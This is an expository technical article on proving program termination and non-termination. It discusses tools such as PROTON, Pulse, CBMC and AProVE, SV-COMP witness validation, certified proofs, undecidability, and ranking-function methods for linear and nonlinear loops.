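| Bugs in open-source software | 44 | 37 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
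| Complex termCOMP programs | 12 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Published vulnerabilities | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Bounty needed at most three copies of the loop body to find about three quarters of the 875 infinite loops, so most of these programs repeat a state almost immediately. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) independently supports searching for repeated states. CPAchecker and Symbiotic, which also use this approach, found the second- and third-largest numbers of non-terminating executions in that paper's comparison.

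Bounty's developers evaluated it themselves, and their paper is a draft that still contains to-do notes. Nearly all of the test programs run forever, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often Bounty would raise a false alarm. In one SV-COMP program, the first repeated state appears only after 2³² iterations, far more than CBMC can unwind. Bounty also did not support recursion, arrays or pointers to structures, and it solved none of eight linked-list programs in one SV-COMP group, while Ultimate Automizer solved seven.

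### Searching large codebases

Metta and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which researchers collected 445 non-termination bugs from more than 3,000 GitHub commits and turned 56 of them into reproducible test programs. The leading termination tools did much worse on these programs than on the usual benchmarks. The programs were simplified versions of the original code, and running a prover on an entire codebase is harder still.

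In *Non-Termination Proving at Scale* (2024), Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn extended Pulse, a bug-finding tool from Meta, to prove non-termination. The extended tool analyses each function separately and reuses the results wherever other code calls the function. It can ignore paths that are too complicated, because one infinite path is enough to prove non-termination. They ran it on libraries with hundreds of thousands of lines each, including OpenSSL and libxml2, and found several previously unknown bugs.

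A later version, Pulse Infinite, analysed more than 100 million lines of C, C++ and Hack, a language related to PHP. In a 2025 paper, its developers reported over 30 previously unknown problems, or about one per three million lines. These results show that a non-termination prover can run on very large codebases, but not how many infinite loops it missed, since a tool that skips difficult paths can report nothing about a function that hangs. A grader can therefore reject code when such a tool finds an infinite loop, but shouldn't accept code just because the tool found none.

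### When PROTON's "terminates" is a proof

PROTON can also return the verdict "terminates", which a bounded search can sometimes prove. CBMC's unwinding assertions option checks whether any execution needs more iterations than the chosen number of copies of the loop body. *CBMC* (2023) explains that a successful check proves a bound on the program's running time. The program therefore halts on every input, and no ranking function is needed.

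Metta and colleagues used this check on one of the published vulnerabilities. EndWatch, a tool that watches for repeated states during test runs, had classified the program as non-terminating. CBMC showed that its loop always ends within 32 iterations, because the loop condition converts an unsigned number to a signed one.

The check works only when the bound is small. The repaired `gcd` function always halts, but it can take more than four billion iterations, so CBMC cannot unroll the loop far enough. For such loops PROTON needs a ranking function, and since version 2.1 it has used a fine-tuned language model to suggest candidates. If a solver confirms a candidate, the result is a proof no matter where the candidate came from.

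A search that finds no repeated state proves much less. Consider this loop:

```c
unsigned i = 0;
while (i != n) i = i + 2;
```

If n is 4,000,000,000, the loop halts after two billion iterations. If n is 4,000,000,001, it never halts, because i is always even. The first repeated state then comes only after 2,147,483,648 iterations, so a search that stops at 1,000 finds no repetition in either case. Metta and colleagues claim only that no repetition occurs within the explored bound. In their experiments, 24 programs labelled non-terminating ran for 1,000 iterations without repeating a state. A tool that answered "terminates" at that point would be guessing, and it would have been wrong about most of these 24 if their labels are right.

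PROTON nevertheless gave no wrong "terminates" verdicts and only one wrong "does not terminate" verdict in SV-COMP 2026, according to Beyer and Strejček. But the results don't show whether a given "terminates" came from an unwinding bound, a checked ranking function or something weaker. A grader should therefore count the verdict as a proof only if it comes with a bound or a ranking function that a second tool can check. Otherwise it is a prediction from a tool with a very good record on public benchmarks.

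### Witnesses for infinite executions

A "does not terminate" verdict is easier to check than to find. In the older of the two formats that SV-COMP accepts, the witness is an automaton that guides a second tool, the validator, to the infinite execution. Each edge of the automaton corresponds to a step in the source code and can carry an assumption about the variables. For the call to the broken `gcd` function, a simplified witness could contain these edges:

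| Edge | Step in the program | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | read a | a = 0 |
| 1 → 2 | read b | b = 5 |
| 2 → 3 | loop condition `a != b` holds | none |
| 3 → 2 | `b = b - a` | none |

The first two edges form the stem, and the other two form the cycle. The validator considers only executions that follow these edges. It must show that the program can reach point 2 and that the cycle can then repeat forever. Both are easy to show here because a and b have the same values after the cycle as before it. If the witness left out the values 0 and 5, the validator would have to find them itself.

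In SV-COMP 2026, a validator had 90 seconds of processor time to check such a witness, a tenth of the prover's limit, but most checks took far less. The validator Witch confirmed 1,298 of the 1,483 termination witnesses in the newer format, taking about one second for each. Ultimate Automizer, which can also act as a validator, confirmed 1,426 but took about half a minute for each.

None of the medal-winning validators wrongly confirmed or rejected a termination witness. In the newer format, however, this is little evidence that they can detect wrong witnesses. A validator earns one point for confirming a correct witness and two for rejecting a wrong one. The maximum score for the 1,483 witnesses was 1,483, so no witness counted as wrong.

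The older format provides a better test because its 1,685 termination witnesses included wrong ones, none of which Ultimate Automizer confirmed. It solved all but 24 of the tasks but received less than half of the available points. The scoring gives a few wrong witnesses as much weight as many correct ones, so Ultimate Automizer probably left many of the wrong ones undecided. This is still safe for a grader, because an undecided witness leads to "unknown" rather than a false accusation.

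SV-COMP also tested validators on 117 handcrafted witnesses, 17 of them about termination. Witch solved 115 of the 117 and made no errors. The correct answers for most other witnesses come from a vote among the validators, which requires at least two answers and 75% agreement. Beyer and Strejček acknowledge that the error counts are therefore not completely objective.

A grader that requires a confirmed witness would have to treat some correct verdicts as "unknown". PROTON gave 162 correct "does not terminate" verdicts whose witnesses no validator confirmed, compared with 42 for AProVE and five for Ultimate Automizer. The grader's designer would also need to choose the validator carefully, because Ultimate Automizer and CPAchecker are both provers and validators, and a tool that checks its own witness may repeat its own mistake.

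### Witnesses for termination

Support for independent checking is much worse for "terminates", the verdict whose reliability matters most for grading. Beyer and Strejček report that witnesses for this verdict were supported only in demonstration mode in 2026, because very few validators could handle them. A "terminates" verdict therefore counted as correct if it matched the known answer for the task. New code has no known answer, so a user of these tools has to trust the prover.

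The newer witness format, version 2.1, can now express termination arguments. One proposal, by Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, uses transition invariants, as Terminator did. A witness for the bubble sort program could contain Terminator's condition on i − j and i, so the validator would not have to find these two functions, though it would still have to do the time-consuming safety check. In 2026, SV-COMP also reduced the time limit for checking correctness witnesses of all kinds from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are easy to check.

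Without such checks, the main evidence for "terminates" verdicts is the provers' record. PROTON, Ultimate Automizer and AProVE, which won the three medals for termination in SV-COMP 2026, made no wrong "terminates" claims there. But the tasks are public, so teams can run their tools on them repeatedly and fix any errors before the final evaluation. Metta and colleagues found that CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer did declare some non-terminating programs to be terminating on the bugs from open-source software. They suspect that the tools handled overflow incorrectly. These were older versions, but errors of this kind would let a hanging program pass.

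### Certified proofs

Some categories of the Termination Competition use stricter checking. Provers can write their proofs in a common format, and a program called CeTA checks every step. CeTA's developers proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that its checks are correct. If CeTA accepts a proof, a bug in the prover can't have made the result wrong.

Most of this work concerns rewriting. For example, a string rewriting system might have the single rule

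aa → aba.

Every step makes the string longer, but rewriting always ends because each step removes one pair of neighbouring a's and creates none. A certificate includes the number of these pairs as its measure, and the checker confirms that the rule lowers it.

The 2026 results show why independent checking is useful. Frohn reports that one string rewriting category received 16 new examples that were meant to run forever without looping. Every tool produced a certified proof that one of them terminates, contrary to what was intended. For another, four tools produced certified proofs that it loops. On a third, AProVE gave a faulty termination proof. The version of AProVE that produces certified proofs also outperformed the ordinary version in this category.

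Certification can also fail for practical reasons. Many certificates failed in two of the string rewriting categories, and Frohn suspects that the competition system stopped the prover Matchbox while it was still printing its proofs. Such a failure doesn't show whether the proof was right, so a grader would have to distinguish incomplete certificates from those that contain errors.

There was also a dispute in the category for integer transition systems, the form into which AProVE translates C programs. VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting answers, and the organisers could not determine which was right. A certificate that a trusted checker accepted would have settled the matter.

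The arithmetic in such proofs is easy to check. For the loop that subtracts y from x, a checker can substitute the solver's values for λ and μ into the two equations from Farkas' lemma and compare the coefficients. The invariant y ≥ 1 also has to be proved, but that only requires showing that it holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

For a C program, the translation into a transition system also needs a proof. Lommen and Giesl explain in *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT) (Competition Contribution)* that AProVE combines the partial proofs from its translation steps and back ends into one complete proof. In 2021, Haslbeck and Thiemann formalised AProVE's method for LLVM code in Isabelle, which is a step towards checking such proofs by machine. Even a fully certified proof would start from the LLVM code, so a grader would still have to trust that Clang translated the C program correctly.

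## What undecidability rules out

Termination is undecidable for programs in a general-purpose language that can use as much memory as they need, which means that no algorithm always stops with the right answer. Even a prover with no bugs and unlimited time would therefore leave some programs without a verdict. It may still succeed on the programs people actually write.

### One input and all inputs

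Whether a program halts on one given input is semi-decidable, which means an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but not every "no". The algorithm runs the program and answers "yes" when the run ends, so it gives no answer if the run never ends.

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` could. One could then write a program that takes a program `p` as input, calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if it is no. Given its own text as input, this program would halt exactly when it does not halt.

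Halting on all inputs is a harder question. Written out, the claim is:

for every input x there is a number t such that the program, run on x, stops within t steps.

For a single x, an algorithm can try t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one that works. With "for every x" in front, there are infinitely many such searches, and no finite number of successes settles the claim. Logicians call claims of this form Π₂. Termination on all inputs is Π₂-complete, meaning that an algorithm can translate any Π₂ claim into the claim that some program always halts. For example, take this Python function:

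```python
def next_twin(n):
    while not (is_prime(n) and is_prime(n + 2)):
        n = n + 1
    return n
```

A program can take a number and search for the next pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It halts on every input exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs, which is the twin prime conjecture, an open problem.

Even a hypothetical device that could always determine whether a program halts on a given input would not be enough to decide whether it halts on every input. Someone could use the device to test inputs one by one and would eventually find one on which the program hangs, if any exists, but the testing would never end if the program halts on all of them.

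No algorithm can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, and none can list exactly the programs that run forever on some input. The second claim follows from Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. For any program p and input x, one can build a program q that ignores its own input and runs p on x. If p does not halt on x, an algorithm that listed exactly the programs that can run forever would eventually list q. Running that algorithm alongside p on x would therefore decide the halting problem, since either p would halt or q would appear on the list. A sound prover must therefore fail to identify some programs that can run forever.

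### A terminating program that the prover cannot pass

The claim about terminating programs has a direct proof, called a diagonal argument. Consider programs that take a natural number and return one, and choose any sound prover. Run it on every possible program text, switching between the runs so that a slow one doesn't hold up the rest. This produces a list p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on of all the programs that the prover passes. (If the list is finite, the prover obviously misses some terminating programs.) Now define:

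```python
def d(n):
    p = passed(n)       # program number n on the list
    return p(n) + 1
```

Suppose that the first three programs on the list return these values:

| Program | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | **7** | 0 | 4 |
| p₁ | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| p₂ | 0 | 3 | **9** |

Then d returns 8, 2 and 10, so its output differs from each program's on at least one input. It halts on every input, because the search for program number n succeeds and that program halts on n, since the prover is sound. But d cannot be on the list, because if it were program number k, d(k) would have to equal d(k) + 1.

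Rewriting d doesn't put it on the list, because the argument uses only the values that d returns and so applies to every program that computes the same function. Extending the prover to accept d as a special case produces a new prover with a new list, and the same argument gives a new d that is not on that list.

This program is contrived because it contains the whole prover and runs it on huge numbers of other programs. The argument proves that every sound prover misses some terminating programs, but how often real tools fail on useful code has to be measured.

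### The boundary for linear loops

Termination is decidable for some restricted kinds of program. For loops that have linear conditions and can start from any values, the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases is as follows.

| Loop body | Is termination decidable? |
|---|---|
| One path, exact linear updates | yes, over the reals, rationals and integers |
| One path, linear inequalities between old and new values | open, apart from special cases |
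| Two paths, each with exact linear updates | no, over the integers |

The loop that doubles p and triples q belongs to the decidable class, although it has no multiphase ranking function. After n iterations, p has been multiplied by 2ⁿ and q by 3ⁿ, so q must overtake p. The decision methods generalise this calculation by working out how the variables grow over many iterations and checking whether the loop condition can stay true.

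In 2004, Tiwari, in *Termination of Linear Programs*, proved that termination is decidable for these loops over the real numbers. One of his examples amounts to

```c
while (x > 0 && y > 0) x = 10*y - 2*x;
```

If y is 3 and x starts at 10, x stays at 10 forever. From any other start, each iteration moves x to the other side of 10 and doubles its distance from 10. For example, 11 becomes 8, then 14, 2, 26 and −22, where the loop stops.

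This update has the eigenvalues −2 and 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the update stretches vectors in a particular direction. A negative eigenvalue flips the vector at every iteration and a complex one rotates it, so both eventually push the variables out of the region where the loop condition holds. Tiwari proved that only the positive real eigenvalues matter for termination. The largest of these eventually dominates, which reduces the termination question to linear equations and inequalities about the starting values.

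His proof assumes that the coefficients are exact rational numbers. For arbitrary real coefficients, *Termination of Real Linear Loops* (Neumann and Tembo, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides termination whenever a small change in the coefficients would not alter the result. The remaining loops have measure zero, so a randomly chosen loop is almost never one of them.

Braverman, in *Termination of Integer Linear Programs*, extended Tiwari's result to the rationals in 2006. The kind of number matters even for very small loops:

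```c
while (x >= 0) x = 1 - 2*x;
```

Over the rationals, this loop runs forever from x = ⅓ and from no other value. Over the integers, it always halts.

Hosseini, Ouaknine and Worrell solved the general integer case in *Termination of Linear Loops over the Integers* (2019). For these loops, deciding whether a loop halts on every input is easier than deciding whether it halts on a single given input. The single-input question is equivalent to the Positivity Problem, the problem of deciding whether every term of a sequence is positive when each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers. This problem has been open since at least the 1970s. Researchers have worked for almost 90 years on the related Skolem Problem, the problem of deciding whether such a sequence ever reaches zero, and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences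 Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) describes it as still open.

Hosseini and colleagues avoid these problems because they need to know only whether the loop runs forever from some integer starting value. Their method cannot classify certain starting values, but they prove that if such a value exists, suitable averages of the states in its run include another integer point from which the loop, perhaps after a few iterations, runs forever. An unclassified value is therefore enough to show that the loop does not always terminate.

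The decision procedure can take exponential time, and a fast one is unlikely to exist. If the loop body changes nothing, the loop runs forever on some input exactly when its condition has an integer solution, so deciding termination is at least as hard as integer programming. *On Termination of Integer Linear Loops* (2014) therefore classifies the problem as coNP-hard.

A more serious limitation for grading is that these results allow a loop to start with any values, while in a real program the code before the loop restricts them. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* lists the version with restricted starting values as an open problem.

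### Branches and inequalities

With branches, a linear loop can imitate any computation. The proof uses counter programs, whose instructions can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is positive and jump. Two counters are enough to make termination undecidable. A loop can execute such a program one instruction at a time, with an extra variable `pc` for the number of the current instruction:

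```c
while (pc < 4) {
    if (pc == 1)      { if (x > 0) pc = 2; else pc = 4; }
    else if (pc == 2) { x = x - 1; pc = 3; }
    else              { y = y + 1; pc = 1; }
}
```

This loop adds x to y one unit at a time when started at instruction 1. Longer counter programs need more branches, but Ben-Amram, Genaim and Masud showed in 2012 that two branches, chosen by the sign of one variable, are always enough. Termination can also be undecidable for loops without branches if their conditions are not linear. Xia and Zhang proved this for polynomial conditions over the integers in *Termination of Linear Programs with Nonlinear Constraints* (2009).

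Undecidability applies to the class of programs as a whole, but termination can be easy to prove for individual programs. For example, the repaired `gcd` function has one loop with two linear branches, and the measure a + b proves that it halts.

Whether termination is decidable for one-path loops whose updates are linear inequalities has been an open question for two decades. These loops arise often in termination proving, for example when a prover translates integer division. Guilmant and colleagues solved the case of two real variables in *The 2-Dimensional Constraint Loop Problem is Decidable* (2024). Goliasova and Karimov reduced the running time to polynomial in *On Deciding the Constraint Loop Problem in Dimension Two* (2026), and their program handles 10,000 constraints in about 44 seconds. They know of no theoretical result for three variables.

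Over the integers, even one variable is difficult. Consider this loop:

```c
while (x >= 2 && x % 3 != 2) x = 4*x / 3;
```

The loop can be written as the linear inequalities x ≥ 2 and 4x − 1 ≤ 3x′ ≤ 4x, where x′ is the next value of x. When x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, no integer x′ satisfies them, so the loop stops. Starting from 7, x becomes 9, 12, 16, 21, 28, 37, 49 and then 65, which leaves remainder 2. A termination proof would have to show that every run eventually reaches such a number.

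*Loop Termination and Generalized Collatz Sequences* (Carelli, 2026) connects loops like this to a conjecture about sequences whose next term depends on the remainder of the current one. If the conjecture is true, termination is decidable in polynomial time for loops with one integer variable. Conversely, any algorithm that decides termination for these loops could settle specific cases of the conjecture. Carelli proves the conjecture for division by 2, but it remains open for every larger divisor.

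### Finite memory

No real computer has unlimited memory, so these theorems don't strictly apply to code on a real machine. PROTON relies on the fact that a program with a fixed amount of memory must return to an earlier state if it runs forever. If such a program takes no input, an algorithm can decide whether it terminates by running it for as many steps as it has possible states. If the program is still running after that, it has repeated a state and will never stop.

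This procedure is infeasible in practice. Two 64-bit variables have 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible combinations of values, and running through them at a billion steps per second would take about 10²² years.

Tools such as CBMC use formulas to reason about many states at once, which often helps, but a loop can still take an extremely large number of steps to repeat a state. Carelli proves that for every n there is a one-path loop with linear inequalities and n binary variables whose shortest cycle has 2ⁿ steps. With 40 variables, a search like PROTON's would have to follow more than a trillion steps before any state repeated.

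Finite memory can also make a "terminates" verdict useless. With an unsigned 64-bit x, the loop `while (x > 0) x = x + 1;` can take about 585 years to wrap around and halt at a billion iterations per second. In Python, the same loop would run until the machine ran out of memory. Someone grading Python code probably wouldn't want to count that crash as termination, so the grader has to assume unlimited memory, and undecidability applies again.

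### Finding a measure and checking one

A grader could instead require the author to submit a termination argument with the code, as Dafny does for many loops. For a single loop, the argument consists of an invariant and a measure. For the loop `while (x > 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }`, where y starts at 1, the author supplies the invariant y ≥ 1 and the measure x. The table shows what a checker has to prove.

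| What the checker has to prove | For this loop |
|---|---|
| The invariant holds at the start | y = 1 implies y ≥ 1 |
| Each iteration preserves it | y ≥ 1 implies y + 1 ≥ 1 |
| The measure is non-negative when an iteration starts | x > 0 implies x ≥ 0 |
| Each iteration lowers the measure by at least 1 | y ≥ 1 implies x − (x − y) ≥ 1 |

Without the author's help, a tool has to find the invariant and the measure together. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* works through this search for almost the same loop, using one inequality as the template for the invariant. The resulting system has 20 unknowns, and some are multiplied together because the invariant's coefficients are also unknown. Solving such systems over the reals is decidable but may take exponential time, and the search fails if the invariant doesn't fit the template.

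The gap between deciding whether a linear measure exists and checking one is wider for integer programs. Deciding whether one exists for a given set of starting states is Ackermann-hard, so the time required can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. This bound is much stronger than the one Ben-Amram proved in 2014. Checking a linear measure and invariant takes polynomial time over the rationals. Over the integers, the check is in coNP, because a single state and its successor are enough to show that an argument is wrong.

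The checker handles branches easily by repeating the proof for each path through the loop body, so the `gcd` loop needs two short proofs that a + b falls. Termination is undecidable for two-branch loops in general, but checking it is routine once the author has supplied the argument.

Whether the check itself is decidable depends on its formulas. Linear arithmetic is decidable, and so is arithmetic on fixed-width machine integers, although large multiplications can make it slow. No algorithm decides all formulas that multiply unbounded integers. A solver may also be unable to decide statements about all elements of an array. In these cases, the checker may have to answer "unknown" as well. As with Lean, a rejection is not evidence that the program runs forever.

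The diagonal argument also applies when termination arguments are supplied with the program. One could run the checker on every program with every possible annotation, list the programs that pass, and build a function d that differs from the nth listed program on input n. So for any sound checker, some terminating program computes a function that no accepted program computes.

More often, the author won't know a suitable measure or won't be able to express it. For the loop that doubles p and triples q, the number of remaining iterations is roughly the logarithm of p/q to base 1.5, which linear arithmetic cannot express. For `next_twin`, a valid measure would prove the twin prime conjecture. The author could get that function accepted by adding an upper limit to the search, but the function would then have to report failure whenever it reached the limit.

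## Nonlinear loops

A simple way to test whether n is prime is to divide it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and to stop once the divisor exceeds the square root of n. Without the divisions, the loop is

```c
i = 2;
while (n >= i*i) i++;
```

A loop that runs while `i * i <= n` is nonlinear because its guard multiplies variables together. If n is 30 and i starts at 2, the loop stops when i reaches 6, because 36 is greater than 30. Loops that multiply variables together in their updates are also nonlinear.

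Over the mathematical integers, the loop has a simple ranking function, n − i, which falls by 1 at each iteration. When an iteration starts, n ≥ i·i, and i·i ≥ i holds for every integer i, so n − i is non-negative. The standard method cannot derive i·i ≥ i, even though the inequality is obvious to a person.

### Why Farkas' lemma is not enough

Farkas' lemma covers only linear inequalities. A prover can make the guard look linear by writing s for i·i and treating s as a separate variable, which gives

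n ≥ s,  i ≥ 2,  i′ = i + 1,  n′ = n.

These formulas also allow states in which s has nothing to do with i, such as n = 0, s = 0 and i = 100, where n − i is −100. The simplified loop can run forever through such states, so it has no ranking function at all. If the prover adds the inequality s ≥ i, the lemma works again, because

n − i = (n − s) + (s − i)

is a sum of two non-negative terms. But there are infinitely many true inequalities about products, and the prover has to pick the ones that help.

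No algorithm can do this for every loop, even when someone supplies the ranking function. Consider

```c
while (x*x*x + y*y*y + z*z*z == 42) ;
```

Consider a loop that runs while x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, with integer variables and a body that changes nothing. It runs forever from any solution of the equation and stops immediately from anywhere else. The conditions on a ranking function concern only iterations that can happen. If the equation has no integer solution, every function satisfies them, even f = 0, and if it has one, no function does. Checking f = 0 therefore means determining whether the equation has an integer solution. Mathematicians searched for decades before Booker and Sutherland found a solution of three 17-digit numbers in 2019. In 1970, Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. *Breaking the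 Mold* (Zhu and Kincaid, 2024) points out that even checking whether a given function ranks a nonlinear integer loop is therefore undecidable.

The check is decidable over the real numbers but can be extremely slow. It can also reject functions that work for integers. For example, i·i ≥ i is false for i = ½, so the proof for n − i needs an invariant such as i ≥ 2.

To confirm a ranking function, a solver has to prove that no state violates its conditions. Solvers often run out of time when the formulas are nonlinear. According to SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), a results page from the yearly competition for SMT solvers, the winner, Yices2, solved 450 of 631 nonlinear problems within 20 minutes each. The solver cvc5 solved 381, but it proved that 85 of the formulas have no solution, compared with 74 for Yices2. Termination provers need this kind of proof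 to confirm a ranking function. The problems come from many applications, so these rates don't predict how often a termination proof would succeed.

### Trial division with 32-bit variables

If i and n are 32-bit unsigned variables and n is 4,294,967,295, the largest value they can hold, then `n >= i*i` is always true and the loop never ends. When i reaches 65,536, its square, 2³², wraps around to 0 instead of exceeding n.

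It also runs forever for the six values just below, from 4,294,967,289 to 4,294,967,294. After wraparound, the largest square of any 32-bit number is 4,294,967,289, so the loop can end only if n is smaller than that. These seven inputs make up about one in 600 million of the possible values, so random tests would probably miss them, as they would the bug in `gcd`. For n between 4,294,836,225 (the square of 65,535) and 4,294,967,288, the loop ends, but only after i has passed the square root of n.

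The full primality test returns as soon as i divides n, and this changes the verdict:

```c
int is_prime(unsigned n) {
    if (n < 2) return 0;
    for (unsigned i = 2; n >= i*i; i++)
        if (n % i == 0) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

This function halts on every input because i eventually reaches a divisor of n, at the latest n itself. For n = 4,294,967,291, the largest 32-bit prime, the guard never fails, so the loop runs until i = n and the function reports that n is not prime. A prover could correctly return "terminates" even though the function's answer is wrong and takes more than four billion iterations. Writing the guard as `i <= n / i` fixes both problems, since the division cannot overflow.

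### Adding squares to Farkas' lemma

In 2005, Patrick Cousot showed how to extend the approach behind Farkas' lemma to polynomials. The lemma writes an expression as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. Squares of real numbers can't be negative either, so the prover can allow them in the sum:

e = λ₀ + λ₁e₁ + … + λₘeₘ + (a sum of squares).

For the trial-division loop, take the template f = a·n + b·i + c. Each iteration lowers f by −b, so b = −1 is enough. The other condition is that f is non-negative whenever n − i² is, and the prover looks for numbers with

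a·n − i + c = λ·(n − i²) + (a sum of squares).

Matching the coefficients of n gives λ = a, so a·i² − i + c must be a sum of squares. This is possible exactly when a and c are positive and 4ac ≥ 1. With a = c = 1, the expression is

i² − i + 1 = (i − ½)² + ¾,

and the ranking function is n − i + 1. Unlike the proof for n − i over the reals, this one needs no invariant about i.

Semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, finds such coefficients efficiently once the tool has fixed the degree of the polynomials. But the usual solvers compute with rounded numbers, so a sound prover has to check the result exactly. The method is also incomplete, because some polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but aren't sums of squares. It also misses arguments that depend on the variables being integers, because squares give facts about real numbers.

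### Building a ranking function from the guard

Zhu and Kincaid search for a ranking function without fixing its degree in advance. Their method collects the polynomials that the loop's formulas bound from below, then looks for a non-negative combination of them that falls by at least 1 at each iteration. In the trial-division loop with the invariant i ≥ 2, these polynomials are n − i² and i − 2. The first is already a ranking function, because the guard keeps it non-negative and each iteration lowers it by (i + 1)² − i² = 2i + 1, which is at least 5.

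Zhu and Kincaid use a weaker arithmetic to make the search decidable. Products obey the usual algebraic rules, so the prover can expand (i + 1)², but it can't assume that a square is non-negative. The method is complete for this arithmetic, meaning that it finds a polynomial ranking function of any degree if one exists, but it can miss functions that are valid only in ordinary arithmetic. For example, if i could start at any integer, n − i² would rise while i is negative. The function n − i would still work, but its proof needs i² ≥ i, which the prover can't derive in the weaker arithmetic.

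Another advantage of the method for whole programs is that extra invariants can't turn a successful proof into a failure. In Brockschmidt and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, extra invariants lowered AProVE's success rate. Zhu and Kincaid report that their tool is competitive on SV-COMP's termination tasks, especially the nonlinear ones.

### Polyranking

In the next loop, both variables can start at any integer, and x can fall, rise and fall again:

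```c
while (x > 0) { x = x + 50 - y*y; y = y + 1; }
```

If y starts at −20, x falls until y reaches −7, rises until y reaches 8, and then keeps falling. Polyranking, which Bradley, Manna and Sipma introduced in 2005, handles such loops by computing how much an expression changes in one iteration, then how much that change changes, and so on.

| Expression | Change in one iteration |
|---|---|
| x | 50 − y² |
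| 50 − y² | −2y − 1 |
| −2y − 1 | −2 |

The last line shows that −2y − 1 falls by 2 at every iteration, so it eventually becomes negative. From then on 50 − y² falls, and once it is negative too, x falls until the loop stops. The tuple (−2y − 1, 50 − y², x) is a multiphase ranking function with a quadratic component that the linear template could not express.

If the loop body has branches, an expression can change in several ways, and the prover has to follow each of them, producing a tree of changes instead of a single chain. The method fails when the changes never become constant. For example, if a loop doubles p, the change in p is p itself, and every further difference is also p.

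This makes polyranking unsuitable for the loop that doubles p and triples q. The test programs for polyranking also provide little evidence about nonlinear code, since *DynamiTe* reports that only one of them is nonlinear.

### Closed forms and KoAT

For some loops, a prover can calculate the values of the variables after any number of iterations. In the last example, if the variables start at x₀ and y₀, then after t iterations y is y₀ + t and x is

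x₀ + 50t − (y₀² + (y₀ + 1)² + … + (y₀ + t − 1)²).

This is a polynomial in t whose fastest-growing term is −t³/3. x therefore eventually becomes negative whatever the starting values, so the loop terminates, and the prover can show this without a ranking function.

*On the Decidability of Termination for Polynomial Loops* (Frohn, Hark and Giesl, 2019) uses such formulas for triangular weakly nonlinear loops. In a triangular loop, the variables do not depend on each other in a circle. In the example, the new x depends on y, but the new y does not depend on x. In a weakly nonlinear loop, no variable is multiplied by itself or another variable in its own update. This excludes `x = x*x`, which makes x grow so fast that it soon takes too much space to write down. The guard can combine any comparisons of polynomials with "and" and "or", so the trial-division loop also qualifies.

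In general, the coefficient of the fastest-growing term depends on the starting values, and the prover must determine whether any starting values keep the guard true forever. This is decidable over the real numbers. Over the integers, it can again amount to solving a polynomial equation, so the method of Frohn and colleagues confirms non-termination whenever it occurs but may search forever if the loop terminates.

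Triangular loops seem to be common. Only 26 of the 1,511 polynomial loops that researchers extracted from the Termination Competition's benchmark collection were not triangular. Frohn and colleagues can convert some other loops into the required form with a change of variables. The loop body must also have no branches, which is a more serious restriction. Like the decision methods for linear loops, the analysis lets the loop start with any values.

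KoAT, which AProVE uses as a back end, applies this technique to individual loops inside larger programs. It derives an upper bound on the number of iterations from the closed form, then combines this bound with those for the rest of the program.

### Learning from runs

The tool that DynamiTe presents guesses ranking functions from executions, much as it guesses recurrent sets. One of its examples computes squares by adding odd numbers:

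```c
int s = 1, t = 1, c = 1;
while (t*t - 4*s + 2*t + 1 + c <= k) {
    t = t + 2;
    s = s + t;
    c = c + t;
}
```

The expression t² − 4s + 2t + 1 is 0 at the start and the updates preserve this, so it is always 0. The guard therefore means c ≤ k, and since c rises at every iteration, the loop halts.

The tool can propose a candidate without deriving this. It runs the program on random inputs, stops any run that takes too long, and records the variables at each iteration. With k = 42, for example, c takes the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. An SMT solver then looks for coefficients that make a linear template decrease from each earlier state to each later one in the recorded runs. The tool proposed k − c after about eight seconds.

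A safety checker must confirm that the guess holds for every input, and the zero expression matters in this step. Ultimate's safety checker took 167 seconds on this example. If the checker finds a counterexample, the tool uses it to generate new runs and tries again.

Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2022), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, replace the linear template with a small neural network. They train it on recorded runs so that its output falls from each state to the next, then use a solver to check whether this holds for all states. The network can be a sum of terms of the form max(0, w·x + b), which is never negative. One such function is

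max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|.

A neural network can rank the loop that moves x towards 0 from either side, which has no linear lexicographic ranking function. Networks can thus learn functions that would otherwise need a specially designed template. But if a loop multiplies variables, the solver still has to reason about those products when it checks the network.

### Results on the termination-nla benchmarks

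DynamiTe's developers created 38 terminating and 39 non-terminating programs because SV-COMP had no nonlinear termination tasks in 2020. They started from programs that compute divisions, square roots, greatest common divisors and power sums, and wrote loop conditions that a prover can analyze only with a nonlinear invariant. These programs became the termination-nla tasks.

One example from SV-Benchmarks (2021), the collection that SV-COMP uses, has the loop condition

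c + 6y⁵ + 15y⁴ + 10y³ − 30x − y < k.

The loop counts y up from 0 and keeps x equal to 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + y⁴. The terms after c always cancel, leaving c < k, so k − c is a ranking function. In C, the polynomial overflows a 32-bit `int` once y reaches 51. On hardware where arithmetic wraps around, the loop would still end, because an equation between polynomials stays true modulo 2³². The trial-division proof fails under wraparound because it relies on an inequality.

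A non-terminating task in SV-Benchmarks has a loop that continues as long as a degree-6 polynomial equals 0, which it always does over the mathematical integers. The states that satisfy this equation form a recurrent set, so the invariant proves non-termination, though it would help prove termination in other loops.

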